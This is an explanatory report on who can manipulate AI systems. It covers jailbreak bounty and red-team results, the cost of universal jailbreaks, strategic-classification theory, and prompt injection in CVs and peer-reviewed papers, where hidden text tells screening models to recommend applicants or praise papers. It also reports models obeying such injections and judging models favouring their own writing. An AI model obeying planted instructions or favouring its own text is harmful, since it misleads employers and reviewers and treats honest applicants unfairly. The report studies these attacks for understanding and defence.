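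The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested four versions of the system. A serious flaw here means an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the usual detail, and a universal jailbreak means one that got it to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme |
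|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Answers judged together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, better second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. This version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic faced less of a trade-off between a strong defence and a usable product than it did in 2025.

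The trend in the table is less certain than it looks. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious flaws on average. Chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, so the production version may be no better than the oldest. Participants reported their own hours, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through the series.

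According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A few specialists could therefore break a safeguard that had held against many motivated participants.

Working jailbreaks also differ in how much they weaken the model, so two people can both have one while one of them gets a much less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had got past the oldest classifiers and measured how each affected Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

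### Experts and novices

Beginners did surprisingly well when safeguards were weaker. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many attempts as they liked. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as experts. Experts got more detailed stories and more often found several ways to succeed. Some novices failed completely, but many succeeded, and they came up with a wider range of approaches than the experts, who tended to copy well-known prompts.

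Novices and experts differed most clearly in how they started. Simply asking for the story never worked, but 39 of the 46 novices began that way, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. Much of the experts' advantage may have been knowing what not to try, which a novice can learn in an afternoon. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made no statistically significant difference.

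This experiment can't fairly be compared directly with Anthropic's tests, because a fake news story is a much easier target than detailed help with a weapon. Self-rated expertise is also a rough measure. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a well-defended model from 2026, with novices and experts attacking the same target for the same number of hours. Doing so would separate the effects of skill and effort better than any contest.

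### Why unequal effort matters more as safeguards improve

One view is that stronger safeguards will concentrate the ability to manipulate AI systems, because exploits will take more time and money to find and fewer people will be able to find them. The opposing view is that the ability will spread whatever providers do, because people share the exploits they find and write software to find more.

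The first view doesn't require anyone to have special talent. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, whoever makes it, and that an ordinary participant makes 79 attempts while one of the top 50 makes 4,780, the averages from the Gray Swan contest. The table below shows each person's chance of at least one success. The top two rows use real success rates from the contest, and the bottom two use invented rates for stronger safeguards.

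| Success rate per attempt | Chance with 79 attempts | Chance with 4,780 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 33% | about 100% |
| 0.05% (invented) | 4% | 91% |
| 0.005% (invented) | 0.4% | 21% |

Against a weak model, persistence makes almost no difference because every attacker succeeds. Against Opus, a persistent attacker is three times as likely to succeed as a casual one. If the attack success rate were a tenth of the rate for Opus, the persistent attacker would be more than twenty times as likely to succeed. Each improvement in the safeguard lowers everyone's chances, but it lowers the casual attacker's proportionally much more. Exploits become rarer, and a larger share of them is held by people who have a great deal of time or the money to pay for someone else's.

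Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, which would widen the gap further, and they copy each other's successes, which would narrow it.

### What an exploit costs in time and money

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on each model. The earlier model took them ten minutes, because a jailbreak that was already public worked. The later model took more than seven hours, roughly forty times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer. Breaking the later model therefore took more skill as well as more time, because an attacker had to invent a jailbreak instead of finding one online.

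Safeguards improved unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that jailbreaking took five hours of work for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute's explanation is that safeguards are strong where companies have worked on them, and most of that work has gone into biology. At the time of the report, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. Claude Fable 5 seems to have been an exception, at least until Anthropic's account in June 2026, although its restrictions on cyberattacks lasted only days.

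*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker with an automated toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built the toolkit to recombine them. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions.

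| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks alone, $58 for every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; more than $14,000 |

Almost anyone can afford $58. A hobbyist probably wouldn't spend $14,000 with no guarantee of finding anything, but a criminal group or a company could. The safeguards at the upper end of the table therefore favor attackers with more resources.

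The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which anyone else would first have to build, and the researchers deliberately held some attacks back. For both reasons, the figures are not market prices. They also assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that the number of universal jailbreaks for some models grew about tenfold with real expertise, so an expert has a large advantage even against models that are cheap to break.

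FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. But according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with the specific attacks the institute reported, so the toolkit may have faced a stronger system than the institute's experts did. Even so, concentration would look like this, with a few specialists getting through where a low-effort attacker with thousands of dollars fails.

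It also suggests a limit to the trend. If specialists still need only hours to develop an exploit, safeguards have mainly shut out people who relied on public tricks, rather than making exploits time-consuming for everyone. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has nevertheless become more hopeful. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard, introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that effective defences were possible.

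### How far sharing spreads the ability

Sharing clearly helps weaker attackers. Some of the jailbreaks that worked for FAR.AI used components from public forums and code repositories, which the researchers say a person could find in about fifteen minutes. In 2024 Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from such places, and four of them usually worked on all three models they tested, whatever the forbidden request. Copying such a prompt takes no skill. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so software may replace some of the skill that experts now supply.

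When an exploit spreads, the provider learns about it too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Publishing a jailbreak therefore gives everyone a technique that may soon stop working, and the techniques that last are more likely to be ones people keep secret. Sharing spreads the ability most effectively when the provider doesn't fix the jailbreak, either because it hasn't tried or because it can't. The maker of an open-weight model, for example, can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

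Open models also limit how long a jailbreak of a closed model stays valuable. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If only one person can unlock a leading model's hacking ability, others can therefore get similar ability from an open model within about half a year, without needing a clever jailbreak. That head start may still be long enough to do a lot of damage.

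The newest data suggest that safeguards concentrate the ability to manipulate the best-defended models in fewer hands, while the ability to manipulate the rest remains widespread. In July 2026, a universal jailbreak cost more than two hundred times as much for some publicly available models as for others. Someone who only wants a forbidden answer can choose the least-defended model capable of giving it, so for that person the ability is still cheap and widely available. FAR.AI makes the same point, arguing that the field is only as secure as its weakest capable model.

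That argument works for jailbreaks but not for attacks on other people. Someone who wants to mislead a particular company's agent can't choose which model the company uses. A great many people could probably mislead an agent that runs on a weak model, but perhaps only a few could mislead one that runs on a strong model, and the transfer results suggest that those few could mislead the weaker agents as well. A deployer that switches to a better-defended model therefore faces fewer potential attackers, but the ones who remain are more capable and have less competition.

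None of these tests covered model quirks, which classifiers do nothing to stop. Finding a quirk takes many comparisons between inputs that differ in one small respect. A recruitment agency that submits thousands of applications can make those comparisons as part of its normal work, while a person applying for one job sees only one result.

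## A model of unequal ability to game a shared decision system

An employer that suspects applicants of inflating their scores can demand higher scores. This keeps out some of the inflators, but also people who deserved the job and couldn't inflate their scores as much. Computer scientists study this problem as "strategic classification". In their models, everyone can manipulate their score, but doing so takes more effort or money for some people than for others.

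### The basic game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between an institution and the people it judges. It introduces the game with a hypothetical school that discovers that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit pupils partly on that basis. Parents can then buy books that nobody will read.

1. Each person starts with true features x, such as the number of books at home. The correct decision about that person is h(x), which is 1 for someone who deserves acceptance and 0 for someone who doesn't.
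2. The institution announces a rule f, which accepts some features and rejects others.
3. Each person sees the rule and can change x to y, at a cost c(x, y).
4. The institution applies f to y, because it can't see x.

If acceptance is worth 1, a person who moves from x to y ends up with f(y) − c(x, y). The best response, written Δ(x), is the y that makes this number as large as possible. Someone whom the rule already accepts should change nothing. Anyone else should find the cheapest y that the rule accepts and move there if it costs less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues label the outcomes −1 and 1, so acceptance is worth 2 in their version. Later papers mostly use 0 and 1.)

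The institution wants f(Δ(x)) to equal h(x) for as many people as possible. It must therefore predict how people would respond to each rule it might announce, and choose a rule that gives the right answer after they have responded.

Hardt and colleagues proved that the institution can efficiently learn a rule almost as accurate as any rule could be if costs are "separable". This roughly means that each set of features has a price and the cost of a move is the difference between two prices, as with buying books. For arbitrary costs, no efficient method can get close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The first result also assumes that everyone faces the same costs.

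### Two groups with different costs

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan drop that assumption in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018). Their main example is the SAT, an American university entrance exam, where richer families can pay for coaching and repeat attempts.

In this example, a university scores applicants from 0 to 1, and anyone with a true merit of at least 0.6 deserves a place. Raising a score costs group A 5 per unit and group B 10 per unit. Since a place is worth 1, members of A will add up to 0.2 and members of B up to 0.1, assuming people who would just break even still raise their scores. The table shows the results for 100 applicants from each group, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

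| Threshold | A gets in from | B gets in from | Undeserving applicants admitted | Deserving applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 from A, 10 from B | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 from A | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 5 from A | 5 from B |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 10 from B |

No single threshold is right for both groups. At 0.7, the university judges everyone in B correctly but admits members of A who fall short. At 0.8, it judges everyone in A correctly, but a member of B now needs a merit of 0.7.

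Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever manipulation costs less for A. Every threshold worth considering lies between the right one for B and the right one for A, and every mistake within that range either admits an undeserving member of A or refuses a deserving member of B. The same is true of decisions based on several features, if costs are linear. Even if the university knows everyone's costs exactly, it can't avoid these mistakes without a separate rule for each group, which the law seldom allows for groups defined by characteristics such as race.

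Between 0.7 and 0.8, the total number of mistakes stays at ten, so a university that only counts mistakes has no reason to prefer either end. This is a special case. In a similar setting with equal groups, Hu and colleagues show that the lenient end is best if each further point is easier to gain than the last, and the strict end is best if each further point is harder to gain.

### What a stricter rule costs everyone else

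Counting a system's wrong decisions leaves out the money and effort that deserving people put into getting the right one. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden. They define it as the least money and effort a deserving person would need to be accepted, averaged over all deserving people, including those who give up because it would take too much.

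In the example, the burden at a threshold of 0.7 is 0.0625 for A and 0.125 for B. At 0.8, it is 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. The stricter threshold quadruples each group's burden and the gap between them, without reducing the total number of mistakes. That seems a good reason to choose 0.7, even though a university concerned only with accuracy would have no preference.

The institution usually gains something from being strict. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the one it would use if nobody manipulated also imposes a higher burden. They also prove that a stricter threshold widens the gap between groups if manipulation is harder for the disadvantaged group, or if it is equally hard for both groups but deserving members of the disadvantaged group start with lower scores. For example, grammatical mistakes in a job application may come from a careless applicant or from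 a careful one who is not a native speaker.

The study checked the second situation against 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raised its threshold to guard against manipulation would therefore add more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the study assumed the cost of raising them, so its calculation is more reliable for the direction in which the gap moves than for the gap's size.

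### Subsidies, separate thresholds and lotteries

An obvious remedy is to help group B manipulate. Suppose the university starts with a threshold of 0.7 and pays half of B's costs, so that both groups can add 0.2. It can then raise the threshold to 0.8 and judge everyone correctly.

The subsidy leaves no applicant in either group better off. A member of B with a merit of 0.65 used to pay 0.5 to reach the threshold of 0.7, and now pays 0.75 to reach 0.8, even after the subsidy. One with a merit of 0.75 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.25. Members of A also pay more, and ten of them lose their places. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and their example has the same structure but uses curved cost functions. In it, the institution pays about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546.

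The theorem shows that subsidies can backfire, not that they usually do. If the university had started with a threshold of 0.8, the same subsidy would have let in ten deserving members of B whom the university had been refusing. The harm occurs when the subsidy leads an institution to adopt a stricter rule, and the institution can avoid this by promising not to raise the threshold.

Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, propose changing the rule itself. They show that a rule can accept the same share of each group, a common test of fairness, and still place a much greater burden on one group, because the burden depends on how far below the threshold the rejected people are. Their method looks for the most accurate rule that keeps the gap in burden below a chosen limit, allowing a different threshold for each group.

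One experiment tested the model on census data for about 251,000 Californians, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000. The experiment assumed that changing a feature was twice as hard for Black people as for white people.

| Rule | Accuracy | Gap in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 84% | 2.23 |
| Constrained to equalise acceptance rates | not compared here | 1.12 |
| Constrained to equalise costs | 82% | 0.04 |

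The method almost closes the gap and lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. But the institution must estimate how hard it is for each group to game the system, and must know who belongs to which group. When the advantaged group consists of people who know an exploit, the institution can't tell who they are, because if it could, it would discount the exploit.

A lottery near the threshold avoids this difficulty. Braverman and Garg (2020) study rules that accept people with some probability in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Suppose the university admits nobody with a score below 0.49 and everybody above 0.71, with the chance of a place rising steadily in between. Adding 0.1 to a score within that range costs A 0.5 and B 1, but it raises the chance of a place by only about 45 percentage points, which is worth 0.45, so nobody has a reason to manipulate.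 The university makes about eleven mistakes on average, compared with ten before, and they fall equally on both groups.

Some applicants would resent losing a place by chance. But *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed thresholds are also unfair, because they inevitably treat some very similar people differently when people can manipulate the system. A more serious limitation is that the lottery deters manipulation by making it not worth the effort or expense, so it does little against a trick that requires neither.

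### Exploits that cost almost nothing

Coaching for an exam costs more the higher a student wants to score. Many exploits, by contrast, take effort to find but very little to reuse. Finding a phrase that happens to raise an applicant's score in a hiring model may take weeks, but adding it to one more application takes seconds. An applicant who already knows the phrase therefore has far less work to do than one who would still have to find it.

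This matters most when places are limited. Suppose the university has 80 places for the same 200 applicants and sets whatever threshold fills them.

| Who can manipulate | Threshold | Places for A | Places for B | Spent by A | Spent by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A at 5 per unit, B at 10 | 0.75 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Only A, with a free trick worth 0.2 | 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
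| Everyone, with the same free trick | 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

When manipulation is expensive, even the advantaged group loses on average. Its members gain five places but spend what ten places are worth. Most of the spending is by people who would have got in anyway but now have to manipulate to keep up. Hu and colleagues likewise find cases in which both groups and the institution would prefer that nobody could manipulate.

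With a free trick that only A knows, A gains ten places at B's expense. This is much closer to private power. The advantage depends on secrecy, because once everybody has the trick, as in the last row, each group gets the places it would have had if nobody did. Until then, spreading an exploit helps the people who learn it but hurts those who still lack it. If half of B learned the trick, the other half would be worse off than before, because the threshold would rise again.

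### One model at many institutions

The model so far has included only one institution. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same plant.

The main result of "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" is that monoculture, in which decision makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the quality of decisions even without an unexpected shock to the shared system. In the model, two firms each want to hire one person, and they choose in random order. Each can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the second firm has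 to take the runner-up from the same ranking the first firm used, with the same mistakes. A separate human evaluator would have given it an independent ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms choose the algorithm even though both would be better off if neither did.

The loss may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst case in a closely related model and calls the result rather reassuring. The effect also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give both firms the best people available.

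*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for many systems failing the same people. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if their failures were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly refuse the same 0.1% of applicants. If they share a model, all three will wrongly refuse the same 10%, and the measure is 100.

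In experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building different systems on one general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model. Training only a small final layer led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model. The models were small by current standards, but the result suggests that systems will differ less when deployers only add their own instructions to a provider's model than when they retrain it.

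Real hiring data suggest the same. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions through pymetrics were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%, although rejection rates varied between positions. The study also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job, but the contrast fits the idea that a shared vendor makes rejections repeat.

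A trick that works on a shared system can work on everyone who uses that system, but how much this matters depends on the market. A single candidate who games a ranking shared by many employers can still take only one job, while a seller who games a shared shopping model can win every sale at once.

### When different models help

Suppose ten employers screen applicants, and a particular trick has a 30% chance of working on any given model.

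| | One shared model | Five unrelated models, two employers each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employers fooled | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of fooling at least one | 30% | 83% |
| Chance of fooling all ten | 30% | 0.2% |

Using five different models instead of one doesn't change how often a trick works on average, but it makes the trick less likely to work everywhere or nowhere. Variety is therefore a good defence against concentrated power, since someone who wants to control a whole market does much better when everyone uses one model. It is a poor defence against individual cheating, and even helps someone who needs only one job, because the trick will probably work on at least one of the five models.

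The calculation assumes that the models' weaknesses are unrelated, but they are often related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies made them. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by that model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been independent.

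That study tested older models, but newer work finds a similar pattern and suggests a cause. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten models from different companies pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training raised the share of candidates the models consistently rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. For the most affected demographic group the figure was 21.7%, mainly because the post-trained models were less likely to choose older people.

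Some of this agreement is desirable, since post-trained models were also better at matching candidates' skills to jobs. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. Agreement about candidates also does not show that a trick that works on one model will work on others, though injections that beat the strongest model in the Gray Swan contest usually worked on other models too.

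Some manipulation transfers between models because it doesn't exploit any one model's peculiarities. An invented degree will work on every model that gives credit for degrees and can't check them. The remedy is to verify the claim, since switching models won't help.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss a compromise in which everyone shares one system that combines several different algorithms. If a quirk adds 0.2 to an applicant's score on one model out of five, it adds only 0.04 to the average. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical, and it protects only against tricks that don't also work on the other models. But a shared system can also be repaired once for everybody, whereas five separate vendors would each have to discover the problem.

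### How well the assumptions hold

The models above assume that manipulation doesn't improve anyone's real merit, but exam coaching often does, because it also teaches some of the subject. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that a separate line of research treats people's responses as genuine changes in behaviour. Suppose half of every increase in the university example is real. At a threshold of 0.7, a member of A who starts at 0.5 now has a merit of 0.6 and deserves the place. The university has made no mistake, but a member of B who also started at 0.5 still can't get in. Hu and colleagues warn that this kind of inequality may be harder to challenge, because the results seem to justify it.

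Manipulation can also correct a mistake. Keswani and Celis give the example of Black activists who reword inoffensive posts because automated moderation wrongly suppresses them. Getting these posts past the filter makes the outcome more accurate. The assumption seems about right for exploits that don't correct a mistake, such as a hidden phrase that helps a weak application succeed.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the institution knows how difficult gaming is for each person. Rough estimates can be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of this difficulty were wrong and there was only a little gaming. But they knew roughly what spammers could change, and a deployer can't estimate how difficult an exploit is to use if it has never heard of it. Gaming can also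 quickly become easier because people copy successful applicants, as *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) emphasises. Someone with well-informed friends may easily learn a trick from them that a stranger would need weeks to find. Sometimes the advantage comes just from choosing the right writing tool, since *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference that is independent of the candidate's quality.

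Finally, the models assume a fixed rule that everyone can see. Outsiders can often work out a secret rule from the decisions, as Hardt and colleagues note, so secrecy is not a dependable defence. But when the rule is secret, people learn it at different speeds. Milli and colleagues mention romance novelists who swapped advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations, and suggest that an institution could raise its threshold gradually as such knowledge spreads, so that it doesn't penalise honest people while few others know the tricks.

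In the original game, the institution moves first and anticipates how everyone else will respond. With a language model, the deployer may not know the whole rule either, so it can't predict those responses. When people exploit a quirk of the model, the person who has run the most comparisons may understand the rule better than the institution that announced it.

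## Manipulation in hiring, peer review, search and shopping

Employers, scientific conferences and shopping services use language models to help choose between people, papers or products. There are usually more candidates than places, so anyone who manipulates the choice takes a place from someone else. Many people try to manipulate these choices, and laboratory tests show that some of their methods can work, but there is very little evidence about what they gain in real decisions.

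### Hidden text in CVs

A job applicant can add text to a CV that software will read but a person won't notice, such as white letters on a white page. The text might list extra skills or tell the model to recommend the applicant. Estimates of how common this is range from 1% to 41%.

The highest figure comes from a 2025 survey of job seekers and hiring managers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. Entrepreneur reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues made the most careful count in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), searching 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ.

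| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| American job seekers who say they have used hidden text | 41% |
| American hiring managers who say they have caught it | 22% |
| CVs that ManpowerGroup scans with AI | about 10% |
| Applications on the survey company's own platform, first half of 2025 | 1% |
| CVs at hireEZ, 2019 to 2025 | 1% |

The 41% is hard to believe. It could be consistent with the 1% figures, since it is a share of people and they are shares of applications. But those who admit to hiding text would then be doing it in only about one application in forty, assuming all job seekers send similar numbers of applications, even though repeating the trick takes no effort. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question. According to Recruiting News Network, the survey asked 1,200 job seekers about "prompt injections", a term many of them may not have known.

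ManpowerGroup's 10% figure covers only the CVs it scans with a new AI system. The company told The Independent that the share of all its CVs with hidden text was probably in single digits. Hidden text isn't always an attempt at manipulation either. At hireEZ, about 2% of CVs contained text that looked hidden, but some of it was decoration or left over from converting the file.

More than 90% of the deliberate attempts consisted only of content such as lists of skills, which makes them closer to false statements than to prompt injections. About 140 of the 196,682 CVs, or one in 1,400, tried to instruct the model. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening by language models became common, because older software searched for keywords too.

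The practice is spread across professions. Applicants for entry-level and executive jobs did it more often than managers, and people with master's degrees slightly more often than people with bachelor's degrees. In the longer of the study's two sets of CVs, the rate rose from 0.6–0.8% in earlier years to 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a sevenfold rise in the number of such CVs between July 2024 and November 2025, but the number grew because hireEZ received many more applications.

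Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound, but this is doubtful because a manual check suggested that about 14% of the CVs their detector flagged were false positives. They also checked 100 unflagged CVs and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, as many as 3% of unflagged CVs could still contain it.

It is unknown whether any of this helped the applicants, because the researchers had no record of who got an interview and chose not to try the trick on working systems. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, told Kingery that the trick would have been completely effective a few years ago. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that it influences neither the software nor the people using it.

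A rough calculation supports the recruiters. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, so if 1% of applicants used hidden text, there would be 24 of them. If hidden text reliably took a CV to the top of the list, those 24 would fill a shortlist of twenty, and employers would soon notice that the visible text of the shortlisted CVs didn't merit a place. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

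Employers can also defend themselves cheaply. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested defences on invented CVs. When the software only filtered out suspicious text, 16.7% of attacks still changed the result, but none did when it kept the CV separate from the model's instructions. This result is surprisingly good, given how often models in other settings mistake the text they are processing for instructions. The defence's designer also built the benchmark.

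hireEZ now uses two detectors that compare what a person would see with what the software extracts. The cheaper one costs about $0.0001 per CV, or $20 for the whole collection. By contrast, two popular detectors that look for suspicious instructions caught 7% of the hidden text or less, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills.

Detection can hurt honest applicants. If an employer rejected every CV that the cheaper detector flagged, about one in seven of the rejected CVs would belong to someone who had hidden nothing. Others might belong to people who had downloaded a free template without knowing it contained hidden text.

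### Models that prefer AI-written CVs

Applicants may be able to gain more by letting a chatbot write part of the CV, which involves no hidden text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs written by people before chatbots became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

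The larger models, all from 2024 or earlier, strongly preferred their own summaries. After an adjustment for measurable features of the writing, the bias ranged from 67% to 82%. Each figure is the gap between two probabilities, so a bias of 82% means that, given two summaries of equal quality, the model would pick its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, but three of the models also preferred their own summaries where human raters had judged the human version better.

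"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this bias, which was much weaker when the competing summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12% and 15.5%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. An applicant probably doesn't need to know which model an employer uses, since any good chatbot would provide much of the advantage.

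Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each of five candidates appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the judging model, and the model shortlisted four of the ten CVs. CVs with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

No real employer took part, and the models tested are now old. In the main test, the models saw only the two summaries, whereas a real screening system would normally read the whole CV. But the 2026 finding that AI evaluators favour applications written by certain models suggests that newer systems have a similar problem.

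Employers can reduce a model's preference for its own writing in two simple ways. They can tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text, or they can combine its vote with those of two small models, which have little preference for their own writing.

| Judging model | Original bias | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
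| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote works better, but it lets two weak models overrule a stronger one, which may make the employer's choices less accurate in other ways.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers before deciding which to accept. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes, and some authors have tried to exploit this by hiding instructions to the chatbot in their papers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported such instructions in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries.

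Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, and none on four similar sites. Seven contained the same sentence, and the rest used only a few other wordings, so most of the authors probably copied the trick. Eighteen is a minimum, because an author could hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper.

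One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doesn't accept this defence, because the hidden text in all 18 papers asked for praise, and a trap would work just as well if it asked for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper.

The copied instructions may have had very little effect. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues added one of them to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o, an older model, for five reviews of each. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. More elaborate instructions that the researchers wrote themselves did work, so skill in writing them still made a difference.

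Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, got a much larger effect from two plain sentences. Across 1,000 papers, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54% without them and 100% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended accepting 94% without them, compared with 43% for human reviewers, so the sentences could raise its rate by at most six percentage points.

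Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) tested newer models on 898 papers from three past conferences. The table gives the range across the conferences. Its last column multiplies the other two for each conference to give the share of all papers that reached a score of 8 out of 10 because of the hidden instruction.

| Model | Papers below 8 without the instruction | Share of those that it lifted to 8 or more | Share of all papers that it lifted |
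|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13–44% | 63–69% | 8–29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53–100% | 0–8% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0.3–5% | 0.3–4% |

Gemini 3 Flash was easy to manipulate, but it would have given most papers a high score anyway. The instruction mostly had no effect on the strict models, whose high scores would mean more. An author also can't know which model a reviewer will use, if any.

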